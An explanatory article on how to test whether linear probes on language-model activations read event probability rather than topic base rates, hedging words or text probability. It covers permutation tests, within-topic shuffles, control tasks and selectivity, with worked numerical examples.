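# Controls separating decoded event probability from base rates, frequency and hedging words

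## What is an event-probability probe, and what else could it be reading?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As it processes a sentence such as "The central bank will cut its interest rate in September", it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. An event-probability probe is a small statistical model that takes these activations as input and estimates how likely the described event is. In this example, it estimates the chance that the bank cuts the rate, not the chance that somebody writes the sentence.

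Researchers train such probes on examples, and likely events differ from unlikely ones in many ways besides their likelihood, so a probe can learn one of those other differences instead. Suppose that in a set of forecasting questions, nearly every question about a large earthquake resolves "no" and nearly every question about whether a scheduled election will take place resolves "yes". A probe that only distinguished earthquake questions from election questions would score well on that set, even if the language model had never estimated a probability. Interpretability researchers have controls for catching this mistake, but they developed most of them on other properties, such as grammar, truth and plausibility, so it matters which property a given probe predicts.

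### How a probe turns activations into a number

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the update as

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ),

where r(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ and Δ(ℓ) is what the layer contributes. A probe can read this vector partway up the stack without touching anything else in the model, which is how *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) decodes the direction of cause and effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers to choose from.

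A linear probe takes the vector h from one layer and one token position and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. If the weighted sum is 0, the readout p is 0.5; a sum of 2.2 gives about 0.90 and a sum of −2.2 about 0.10. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts only w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A readout of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

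A probe with thousands of weights, trained on perhaps a few hundred questions, can fit its training examples almost perfectly by chance. Only its score on held-out items counts, and the way those items are chosen matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether copying a hidden state from a run with written reasoning into a run without it recovers the correct answer. States from the same chain of reasoning closely resemble each other, so the study divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which decodes dimensions of how models explain people's behaviour, goes further and holds out a whole type of scenario at a time, so that a probe benefits less from backgrounds and templates shared by training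 and test items.

A linear probe is useful here because a more flexible one could compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, so its success would be weak evidence about the language model. Saurez and colleagues also argue that linear probes should work because a transformer's output layer applies a linear map to the residual stream, so any property that passes through that map has to sit in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. When they gave a small network a non-linear output layer instead, it reached about 95% accuracy on modular division, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the activations contain the information.

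### Five quantities that go by the name of probability

Suppose we ask a model the forecasting question "Will the central bank cut its interest rate in September?" The prompt includes a news item in which an analyst calls a cut "very likely", and the model answers "No". This example involves at least five different numbers. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | In the example | Value |
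|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event in the world | How likely the bank really is to cut | 30% |
| Model's own estimate | How likely a cut is according to the model | 10% |
| Confidence in the answer | How likely it is, according to the model, that "No" is correct | 90% |
| Text probability | Probability of the exact words "The central bank will cut its interest rate in September" | One in many billions |
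| Asserted probability | What the analyst's "very likely" conveys | Around 85% |

A model's estimate of an event's probability can differ from the true probability, even for a coin flip. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models often start with a biased estimate of how a coin will land, and move towards the coin's true behaviour once the prompt contains enough flips.

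A model's own estimate can't be looked up in any single place, but one can ask the model for a number or infer an estimate from many of its answers and choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that, for the best models, one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all outputs together. It recovers much less for weak models, so the stated number is a decent stand-in for the estimate only in strong models.

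People most often mistake answer confidence for event probability, because for a yes/no question each converts into the other. If the model answers "Yes" with confidence c, the event probability is c. If it answers "No" with confidence c, the event probability is 1 − c, so 90% confidence in "No" means an event probability of 10%. A perfect confidence probe would therefore read 0.9 both for an event the model considers 90% likely and for one it considers 10% likely. For questions with open answers, the conversion is incomplete, because 40% confidence that a particular party will win doesn't show how the other 60% is divided among the other parties. The prompt in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) asks for a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, which is answer confidence. *Hindcast* (2026), a test of forecasting on replayed prediction markets, has each forecaster return a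 probability for "Yes", a chosen option and a self-reported confidence as separate outputs.

Text probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists it separately from a probability that a model prints as a number. Text probability depends on wording as well as on the event described. "The monetary authority shall lower its benchmark rate in September" may describe the same decision as the sentence in the table but have a different text probability, and adding words can only lower that probability further.

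The analyst's "very likely" expresses the analyst's estimate, which may differ from the model's. Turning the phrase into a number requires a convention, which *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) measures by prompting language models for the number from 0 to 100 that a word or phrase stands for and comparing their answers with a human benchmark. A probe that returned 0.85 for the central bank question might have picked up only the analyst's phrase.

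### What the training label lets a probe claim

The most direct label is whether the event happened. Prediction markets, where people bet on real events, supply many such labels. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from more than 600,000 on Polymarket. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring them. An outside source records the outcome, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and an experimenter can choose questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. A single outcome is a noisy label, because a 30% event that happens is labelled the same as a certain one. The noise averages out over many questions, because for cases the probe cannot distinguish, the readout that minimises cross-entropy is the share in which the event happens.

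A probe trained this way can show that the activations contain something that predicts outcomes, but not that the model itself represents the odds. If the activations reveal only that a question is about earthquakes, the probe can learn from the labels how rarely earthquake questions resolve "yes". The odds then come from the probe's training, and the model supplies only the topic.

Crowd or market forecasts give a graded label in place of a 0 or 1, but the label depends on when the forecast is taken. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares markets with language models at different times before resolution. Some models do better at long range, while the market does better close to the end, as news comes in. A market price from the last hour therefore reflects information that the model never had. A probe trained on prices can be shown only to agree with a particular crowd at a particular time.

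Human ratings suit everyday events without betting odds. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences that experts sorted into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable (chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire and yesterday, respectively). It also uses ordinary people's judgements, including ratings of how likely an event seemed. The directions in activation space that separate such categories, called modal difference vectors, track plausibility category, which is coarser than probability. A probe that matches the ratings shows agreement with human judgement, including its mistakes.

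If experimenters build the chances into the task, with dice, cards or a simulated process, they can know the correct probability to any desired precision. This supports the clearest claims about accuracy, but the task is artificial, so success on a card game may not carry over to questions about central banks.

Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's own output. For example, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses samples of a model's numerical predictions to train probes that recover the spread of those predictions. Such a probe can be described as predicting the model's output, whether or not that output is accurate.

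### Three scores, and what calibration leaves open

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher readout than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe gives readouts of 0.9 and 0.4 to two events that happened, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not. The event that happened has the higher readout in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every readout would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. AUROC is also useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the study of copied reasoning states, only 17% of states rescued the answer in one model, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been 83% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.5.

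The Brier score is the mean squared difference between readout and outcome, and lower is better. For the same four events it is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.2²)/4, or about 0.19.

Expected calibration error measures how closely the readouts match the frequencies of events. One sorts the readouts into bins, takes the gap between the average readout and the share of events that happened in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting by bin size. If ten events get a readout of 0.7 and five of them happen, the gap is 0.2. If another ten get 0.2 and two happen, the gap is 0, and the expected calibration error across both bins is 0.1. Two sets of readouts can rank events equally well but differ in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for answer correctness on a forecasting model. The probe matched the model's stated confidence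 on AUROC but had about half the calibration error.

A probe that reads only a question's topic can be well calibrated, so good calibration isn't a sign that a probe reads event probability. If 80% of 50 questions on one topic resolve "yes", and 20% of 50 questions on another do, such a probe returns 0.8 for every question in the first group and 0.2 for every question in the second. Its calibration error is zero, its Brier score is 0.16 (against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5), and its AUROC is 0.80. But within either topic, it cannot distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

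Li and colleagues deal with this problem for forecasts that models state in words by splitting the Brier score into reliability (the calibration gap) minus resolution (how far the forecasts separate groups with different outcome rates) plus uncertainty (how evenly balanced the outcomes are). They also compare each model with a forecaster that always gives the overall share of "yes". On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, this forecaster scored 0.216. A constant forecast equal to a share r scores r(1 − r), so one of the two outcomes must have come up about 32% of the time. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. Without the 0.216 for comparison, 0.19 might have looked respectable. Even clearly beating a single constant doesn't rule out a readout that varies only by topic, as in the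 invented example.

### What goes together with likelihood

A correlate is any property that varies with event probability in the data, so that a probe could score well by reading it instead. Topic is the clearest example, as the earthquake questions show. The template of a question can also be a correlate within a single topic. A probe could do fairly well by recognising the word "still", because questions like "Will the prime minister still be in office on Friday?" mostly resolve "yes", while questions about a change within a few days, such as "Will the prime minister resign by Friday?", mostly resolve "no".

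A probe could also be reading how the text is written. Journalists write that a scheduled launch "is expected to" go ahead and that a distant merger "might" happen, so hedging words carry real information about likelihood. A probe can detect these words without detecting whether they are warranted. Emotional tone is also linked to probability, because catastrophes are rare and people describe them in alarmed language. A probe that detected alarm would correctly give catastrophes low probabilities, but it would also give a low probability to an ordinary event that someone described in a panic.

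Mention frequency, or how often an event appears in the training text, is a less predictable correlate because its correlation with probability can be positive or negative. Newspapers cover regular events such as elections heavily, but they rarely report that a plane landed safely, and Lepori and colleagues note that web text overrepresents unlikely events. A probe that relied on mention frequency could therefore do well on one dataset and rank events in the wrong order on another.

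Text probability tends to loosely follow the likelihood of the event described, because sentences about ordinary events put together words that often occur together. For example, "ice" is easier to predict after "chilled a drink using" than "yesterday" is. For models with at least two billion parameters, Lepori and colleagues found that modal difference vectors sorted sentences by plausibility category at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. A probe could still read text probability from the hidden states. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used a regression to recover it from them moderately well, and found that it correlated moderately with the scores of a probe trained on grammaticality.

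### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Even if no correlate could explain a probe's success, the probe would show only that the information can be decoded. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the standard point that probing measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether it plays a causal part in what the model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that researchers built a rich catalogue of information present in model activations from 2016 to 2019, and urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. In the central bank example, the analyst's name is presumably decodable, but the forecast need not depend on it.

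The claim that a model represents and uses an event probability needs further evidence. Changing the activations along the direction the probe found should change the model's predictions or choices to match. A few recent studies decode event probability itself, in games and artificial processes where the experimenter can compute the correct probability, but they vary in how fully they meet this standard.

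Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on over two million simulated poker hands and decoded a player's equity, the chance of winning as estimated by simulation. The probe's outputs correlated with equity at 0.59, but the probe was a two-layer network, so it could do some of the calculation itself. Strong hands also win more often than weak ones, and a similar probe identified the rank of the hand with about 98% accuracy. The 0.59 correlation might therefore arise because the activations encoded the cards and the probe roughly estimated their value.

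Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, processes that move between a few unseen states with fixed probabilities and emit a letter at each step. Anyone who knows the rules can use the letters so far to compute how likely the process is to be in each state. Linear probes recovered these state probabilities from the residual stream, explaining 83% to 99% of their variance at the best layer, depending on the process and the model.

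In this setting the next event is also the next token, so event probability and text probability are hard to distinguish. For one family of processes, Mess3, the state probabilities and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe could distinguish which of them the activations represent. For two other families, Wing and Strata, the activations predicted the state probabilities better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so they contained more than the next-letter probabilities. Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations at the last ten positions to match a different history, and the models' predictions moved towards what that history implied. Inserting a random set of probabilities had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use the state probabilities, although Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the next-letter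 component alone could be producing the effect.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) had three open models repeatedly play a two-action game against an opponent who chose at random with fixed odds. A linear probe estimated those odds more accurately than the models did when asked. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction brought the models' play closer to the target in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, so the models use the information, but weakly. In about 95% of games, a player who acted on the decoded odds would have earned more than the models did.

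Sobotka and colleagues also trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw game history, without a language model. It stayed near chance on harder targets, such as the game's equilibrium strategy, but nearly matched the probe on the opponent's odds, because a good estimate of those odds is little more than a count of past moves. That count is the right basis for a forecast in this game but might be a poor one for a central bank's decision in September, where a probe that had learned to read the count would still rely on it.

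## What do shuffled labels and control tasks rule out?

A probe can get a good held-out score by luck, especially if the test set is small or the researcher kept the best of 32 layers. The simplest protection is to train the same probe on meaningless labels. Shuffling the real labels shows how high a score luck can produce, and giving each word or topic a random label shows how much the probe can memorise. Both controls take little compute and are worth running first, but a probe that relies only on the word "likely" can pass them both.

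### The permutation test, step by step

Suppose a probe trained on the outcomes of a few hundred forecasting questions reaches an AUROC of 0.74 on held-out questions. A permutation test compares this score with what the same procedure produces when the labels mean nothing:

1. Train the probe on the real labels and record its held-out score, here 0.74.
2. Shuffle the labels among the questions and leave the activations where they are. The number of "yes" labels stays the same, but each question now has an arbitrary one.
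3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels and score it against the shuffled labels of the held-out questions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times and count b, the number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

If 4 of 999 shuffled runs reach 0.74, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Retraining in step 3 tests whether the data allow any classifier of the probe's kind to beat chance. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) points out that re-scoring the original probe against shuffled test labels tests only whether that particular classifier beats chance. For the retraining test, the whole procedure has to be repeated on the shuffled labels, including the search for a good layer. If 32 layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Neighbouring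 layers are strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but there is no need to guess it if every shuffled run also picks its own best layer.

The 1s in the formula keep the p-value from ever being zero. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. So b is 0 by chance in one of every m + 1 tests on average, and the simpler formula, b/m, then gives a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example from genetics. With 30,000 genes, 1,000 shuffles for each and no real effects, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A probing study that scanned 32 layers at 100 token positions, with 100 shuffles each, would produce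 about 32 such zeros. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the 1s is equivalent to counting the original order as one of the shuffles. If some shuffles repeat, the formula gives a p-value slightly too high, which is safer than one that is too low.

The number of shuffles also sets the lowest possible p-value. The usual software for this test, scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score*, runs 100 shuffles by default, so p can't go below 1/101. In the documentation's example, a classifier scores 0.810, while the shuffled runs average 0.505 with a standard deviation of 0.057. The p-value is 0.010, the minimum for 100 shuffles. The scores are more informative because the real score is more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average.

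How the labels are shuffled also matters. Suppose a dataset describes each of 60 events in five phrasings, and phrasings of the same event appear in both the training and the test set. The probe can then identify the event and reproduce the outcome it learned in training. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes the same problem in medicine, where a classifier trained on several recordings from each person can learn to identify the person instead of the disease, and reports a high degree of this in data from a Parkinson's study. Shuffling all 300 labels separately would hide the problem, because the five phrasings of an event would no longer share a label for the probe to learn. Shuffling the 60 outcomes among the events keeps the label shared, so probes trained on the shuffled labels can use the same shortcut and score well above chance.

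### A probe that reads one word passes

A low p-value from a shuffled-label test is evidence against one null hypothesis, that the activations and the labels are independent. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes the test as assessing whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data. Many structures other than event probability would also produce a low p-value.

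Suppose a dataset has 200 invented news items, each about a different event, and 100 of the events happened. The word "likely" occurs in 90 of the items about events that happened and in 10 of the others. A probe that uses only this word, predicting "yes" whenever it occurs and "no" otherwise, is right about 90 events in each group, so its accuracy is 90%. When the labels are shuffled, about half of the 100 items containing "likely" get a "yes" label, as do about half of those without it, so the same rule is about 50% accurate. The probe therefore passes the shuffled-label test with a gap of about 40 points, even though it uses only the word "likely".

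It would also pass by a wide margin. Shuffled accuracies on 200 items have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so 90% is more than 11 standard deviations above their mean, and the p-value would be 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give. This result is correct, because the activations do contain something that correlates with the outcomes, but it doesn't show that this something is event probability. A probe that detected an alarmed tone, a question template that hints at the outcome or a frequently mentioned name would pass too, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every correlate at once.

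Ojala and Garriga also studied a test that shuffles the features instead of the labels. Applied to a probe, it would shuffle the values of each entry in the activation vector separately among events with the same outcome. Each entry would keep its own relation to the outcome, but the entries would no longer vary together. If the score drops, the probe was relying on combinations of entries. The test helps explain how a probe works, but it wouldn't show whether the probe relies on the word "likely" either.

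### Shuffling within a topic or template

A more selective shuffle can catch a correlate if the researcher knows which one to look for. In the earlier invented data, there are two topics of 50 questions each, and 80% of the questions on one topic and 20% on the other resolve "yes". A probe that reads only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80 and easily passes an ordinary permutation test. If we shuffle the labels only among questions on the same topic, each topic keeps its share of "yes" answers. A probe retrained on the shuffled labels can still learn which topic has more of them, so it also gets about 0.80, and the original score is not unusually high by comparison.

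Shuffling labels within each topic changes the null hypothesis. An ordinary shuffle tests whether the activations are related to the outcomes at all, while a within-topic shuffle tests whether they are related among questions on the same topic. This is because, as *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) explains, the within-topic shuffle preserves the topic's links to both the labels and the features, and removes only the association between features and labels that the topic doesn't explain.

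Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, tried this on simulated medical data, where the correlate might be a patient's age or sex. In one simulation, the features carried both a disease signal and a strong signal from the correlate. The shuffled AUROCs lay near 0.9, but the real classifier reached about 0.98, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched it. In another simulation, the features carried only the correlate's signal. The classifier still scored about 0.75, but this was well inside the range of shuffled scores (p = 0.59). When the correlate had no relation to the disease, the shuffled scores centred on 0.5, as in an ordinary test.

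It seems natural to subtract the average shuffled score from the real one and call the difference the probe's performance without the correlate. For covariance, Chaibub Neto proves that this is right. If X is a feature, Y the label, C the topic and Y* a within-topic shuffle of Y, then

partial covariance of X and Y given C = Cov(X, Y) − average of Cov(X, Y*).

The covariance of X and Y is the sum of a between-topic part and a within-topic part. Shuffling within topics keeps the between-topic part and makes the within-topic part zero on average, so subtracting the average shuffled covariance from the original leaves only the within-topic part. AUROC doesn't separate as neatly into these two parts, so the same subtraction is only a rough guide.

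A high shuffled score doesn't prove that the probe uses the topic. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) tested a correlate that had no effect of its own on the features, and found that the method wrongly flagged it when it was sufficiently correlated with the label. The two invented topics show how this can happen. A probe could decode the outcome of every event perfectly without using the topic. Of the 50 events that happened, 40 belong to the first topic and 10 to the second. A within-topic shuffle gives a "yes" label to 80% of those 40 and 20% of those 10, which makes 34 of 50. By the same calculation, 16 of the 50 events that didn't happen get a "yes" label. The perfect probe therefore gets an AUROC of 0.68 on shuffled labels. So a real score that beats the within-topic shuffles is good evidence that the probe uses something beyond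 the topic, but the size of the shuffled scores doesn't measure how much it relies on the topic.

The same method works on the one-word probe if the researcher thinks to shuffle labels separately among items with and without "likely". Every shuffle then leaves 90 "yes" labels among the 100 items that contain the word, so the word-only probe scores 90% on the shuffled labels too, and the 40-point gap disappears. But if the items also say "expected to" and "on track to", splitting them by "likely" alone captures only part of the correlate. Chaibub Neto similarly warns that, for continuous correlates such as age, the test underestimates the confounding if the bands are too coarse.

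Shuffling within finer groups can weaken the test. With 20 topics, 5 templates and the presence or absence of "likely", there are 200 possible groups, and 300 questions would leave most of them with one or two members. If all the members of a group have the same outcome, shuffling leaves their labels unchanged, so the group contributes nothing to the test. With fine enough groups, the p-value will be high whatever the probe decodes. One way to avoid such small groups is conditional probing, which measures what the activations add to a known correlate.

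The "groups" option in scikit-learn's function passes the group labels to a splitter that keeps whole groups out of training, but it also restricts the shuffle to within those groups. Someone who only wanted to hold out whole topics would therefore change the null hypothesis unintentionally.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on shuffled labels has no pattern to learn, so its score gives little indication of how well it could learn a pattern unrelated to the property of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this, using part-of-speech tagging. In this task, a probe predicts from a word's activations which of 45 tags the word has, such as singular noun or adjective. The activations came from ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates the large transformers.

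Hewitt and Liang made the control task by drawing a random tag for each distinct word and giving that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "bank" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the corpus. They drew each tag in proportion to its frequency in real text, so that the control task had roughly the same mix of labels as the real one. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

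A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real tags alone doesn't distinguish the two probes, even though the one with the hidden layer could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. On the harder task of predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

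Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make probes memorise less. The most popular method at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or hidden units during training, but it didn't reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix in a similar way raised its selectivity to 33.0. Probes in common use evidently had far more capacity than the task required.

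Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. A researcher who chooses the layer where an event-probability probe scores best could likewise be choosing the layer where the topic is clearest.

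A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised its labels in the real task. The hidden-layer probe may well have decoded grammatical information when trained on real tags. Its low selectivity makes its score hard to interpret, but doesn't prove the score spurious.

### Giving each topic a random probability

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging but judged that the method does not apply to sentence-level tasks, because it assigns random labels to words. Event probability is a property of a whole sentence or question, so a control task for it can instead assign random labels to topics, question templates or event types.

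The researcher draws a random probability for each topic, preferably from the distribution of real base rates. Earthquakes might get 0.7, elections 0.2 and interest rates 0.9. Every question on a topic has that topic's number as its target, in both training and test, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. For a yes/no version, each topic gets a random 0 or 1. Selectivity is the gap between the probe's scores on the real and control targets, using the same measure for both. Ideally, the researcher repeats the draw several times, because with only ten topics a random assignment can resemble the real base rates by chance.

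A linear probe should learn this control task easily. Suppose there are 50 topics and the activation vector has 4,096 entries. If the topics' average activations are linearly independent, the probe can memorise any 50 numbers assigned to the topics, because some weight vector maps each average to its assigned number. Memorising is much harder with thousands of templates and only a few questions on each. Selectivities from datasets with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

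The control also stops working if the researcher holds out whole topics, which is otherwise good practice. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible control accuracy depends on how many test items belong to groups seen in training. If s is that share and c is chance accuracy, the ceiling is

s + (1 − s)c.

For a yes/no task with chance at 50%, the ceiling on control accuracy is 100% when the probe's training data covers every test topic, 80% when it covers the topics of 60% of the test questions, and 50% when it covers none. The probe can't learn a topic's random number from the training data if that topic appears only in the test set. When all test topics are held out, the control score therefore falls to chance however well the probe memorises, and selectivity is the real score minus chance. Reporting high selectivity as additional evidence would then count the same result twice.

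The one-word probe does well on this control too. If "likely" is spread evenly over the topics, it is unrelated to their random labels, so a probe restricted to that word scores 50% on the yes/no control task. It scores 90% on the real task, which gives it a selectivity of 40 points, higher than that of any probe in Hewitt and Liang's study.

### Random labels can depend on the representation

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a probe learns random labels without help from the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, an early transformer language model. They compared two ordinary probes, one linear and one with hidden layers, with a prompting method that keeps GPT-2 frozen and learns a prefix that gets the model to produce the label. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset.

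| GPT-2 | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Trained | Hidden-layer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Reset | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Reset | Hidden-layer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Reset | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, so it looks like the one most prone to learning the task on its own. But on the reset model, it does barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while both probes learn a good deal, which makes prompting look the least prone.

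The random-tag column explains the contradiction. Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. It is lower for the other copy of GPT-2 than for the trained one, by 13 points with the linear probe, 24 with the hidden-layer probe and 67 with prompting. The trained model evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which helps with random labels as well as real ones.

A good forecasting model presumably represents the topic of a question very clearly, so a probe on its activations would do well at recalling probabilities assigned to topics at random. The probe's selectivity would then be low even if the activations also contained a good estimate for each event. Selectivity works best for comparing different probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between models, or between layers of one model, may reflect only how clearly each represents the topic.

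### A version for graded labels

Selectivity subtracts one accuracy from another, which doesn't suit a probe trained to match market prices or other graded probabilities. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a ratio of errors instead, in a study that decoded the coordinates and populations of cities and countries:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task).

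A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better on the real targets than on the control scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Liétard and colleagues made their control by randomly permuting the targets ten times, so it is a shuffled-label control, although they call it a control task. It does not measure how well a probe can memorise groups. Accordingly, in the one yes/no task, predicting whether two countries share a border, the control accuracy was close to 50% for every model.

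A model with a large real error can still score well on this ratio if its control error is high enough. When a linear probe predicted countries' populations, GPT-2 had the largest real error of the six models but also the best error reduction, 0.372, because its control error was unusually high. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored −0.242.

The same thing could easily happen with market prices. Suppose a probe has a squared error of 0.04 and the prices have a variance of 0.05. A control probe that learned nothing and always returned the average price would have an error of 0.05, so the real probe's error reduction would be 0.2. If the control probe instead overfitted its shuffled training labels and had an error of 0.08, the error reduction would be 0.5, although the real probe hadn't improved. Comparing the real probe with a constant forecast as well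 would expose this.

### Two controls for one correlate

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both a control task and a restricted shuffle. Its probes predict whether a copied reasoning state recovers the correct answer. States from early in the chain do so more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. Position is a confound here, as topic is in forecasting.

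In the origin control, all states at the same position get one fixed random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's method. The control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.615 across 25 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, so position is partly readable. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's true success rate. These control probes averaged 0.552, so those rates alone don't help much. The real probes averaged 0.836. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the origin control averaged 0.599, the within-position control 0.532 and the real probes 0.796.

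Both controls are worth using for event probability. Assigning each topic a random probability would show how well a probe can use the topic, and shuffling the real labels within each topic would show how well it could score from base rates alone. If the probe predicts the random probabilities very well but the real base rates barely differ between topics, the topic can't explain a high score.

However, averages can hide a failure. On a set of questions about causal judgement, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.524, slightly below its origin control and only 0.042 above its within-position control. Neither control accounts for question difficulty. If most states from an easy question recover the answer, a probe could do well by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels across questions at each position destroys this pattern too, so such a probe would pass for the same reason as the one that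 reads only "likely".

The study also tested its probes on tasks they had not been trained on. It dropped the origin control there because the random labels for positions in one task have no relation to those in another, the same problem that arises with held-out topics. It could still use the within-position control, since the tendency for early states to do better could carry over between tasks. That control's probes scored only 0.518 and 0.507 for the two models, and the real probes outscored them in 581 and 587 of 600 pairs of tasks.

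### Untrained models and random directions

Resetting a model's parameters, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan did, gives a baseline for what a probe can get from the text and the architecture without training. How much is reset matters. Hewitt and Liang used an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's existing word vectors, and a linear probe on it tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo itself. A linear probe on GPT-2 with every parameter reset reached only 38.84%. The models and training set-ups differ, but the word vectors probably explain much of the gap, because most words have a usual part of speech and a good word vector encodes it.

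The untrained-network baseline suits sentence-level tasks. Aduah and Meyer used an untrained recurrent network as a baseline when they decoded the topic of news articles. For Luganda, a language with little training text, some layers of the trained models did worse than the untrained network, a result Aduah and Meyer could not explain. Without the baseline, readers might have mistaken the accuracy of those layers for knowledge of Luganda.

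An untrained model can help identify an event-probability probe that relies on a single word, such as "likely". Even with random parameters, a transformer gives that token its own vector and mixes some of it into later positions, where a probe may pick it up. If a probe scored 85% on the untrained model and 90% on the trained one, most of that accuracy would require no forecasting ability. A low score on the untrained model would be less informative, because the random network might have made the word unrecoverable, and training makes topics and hedging words easier to decode as well as likelihood. A classifier given only the text tests more directly whether wording alone could explain the result.

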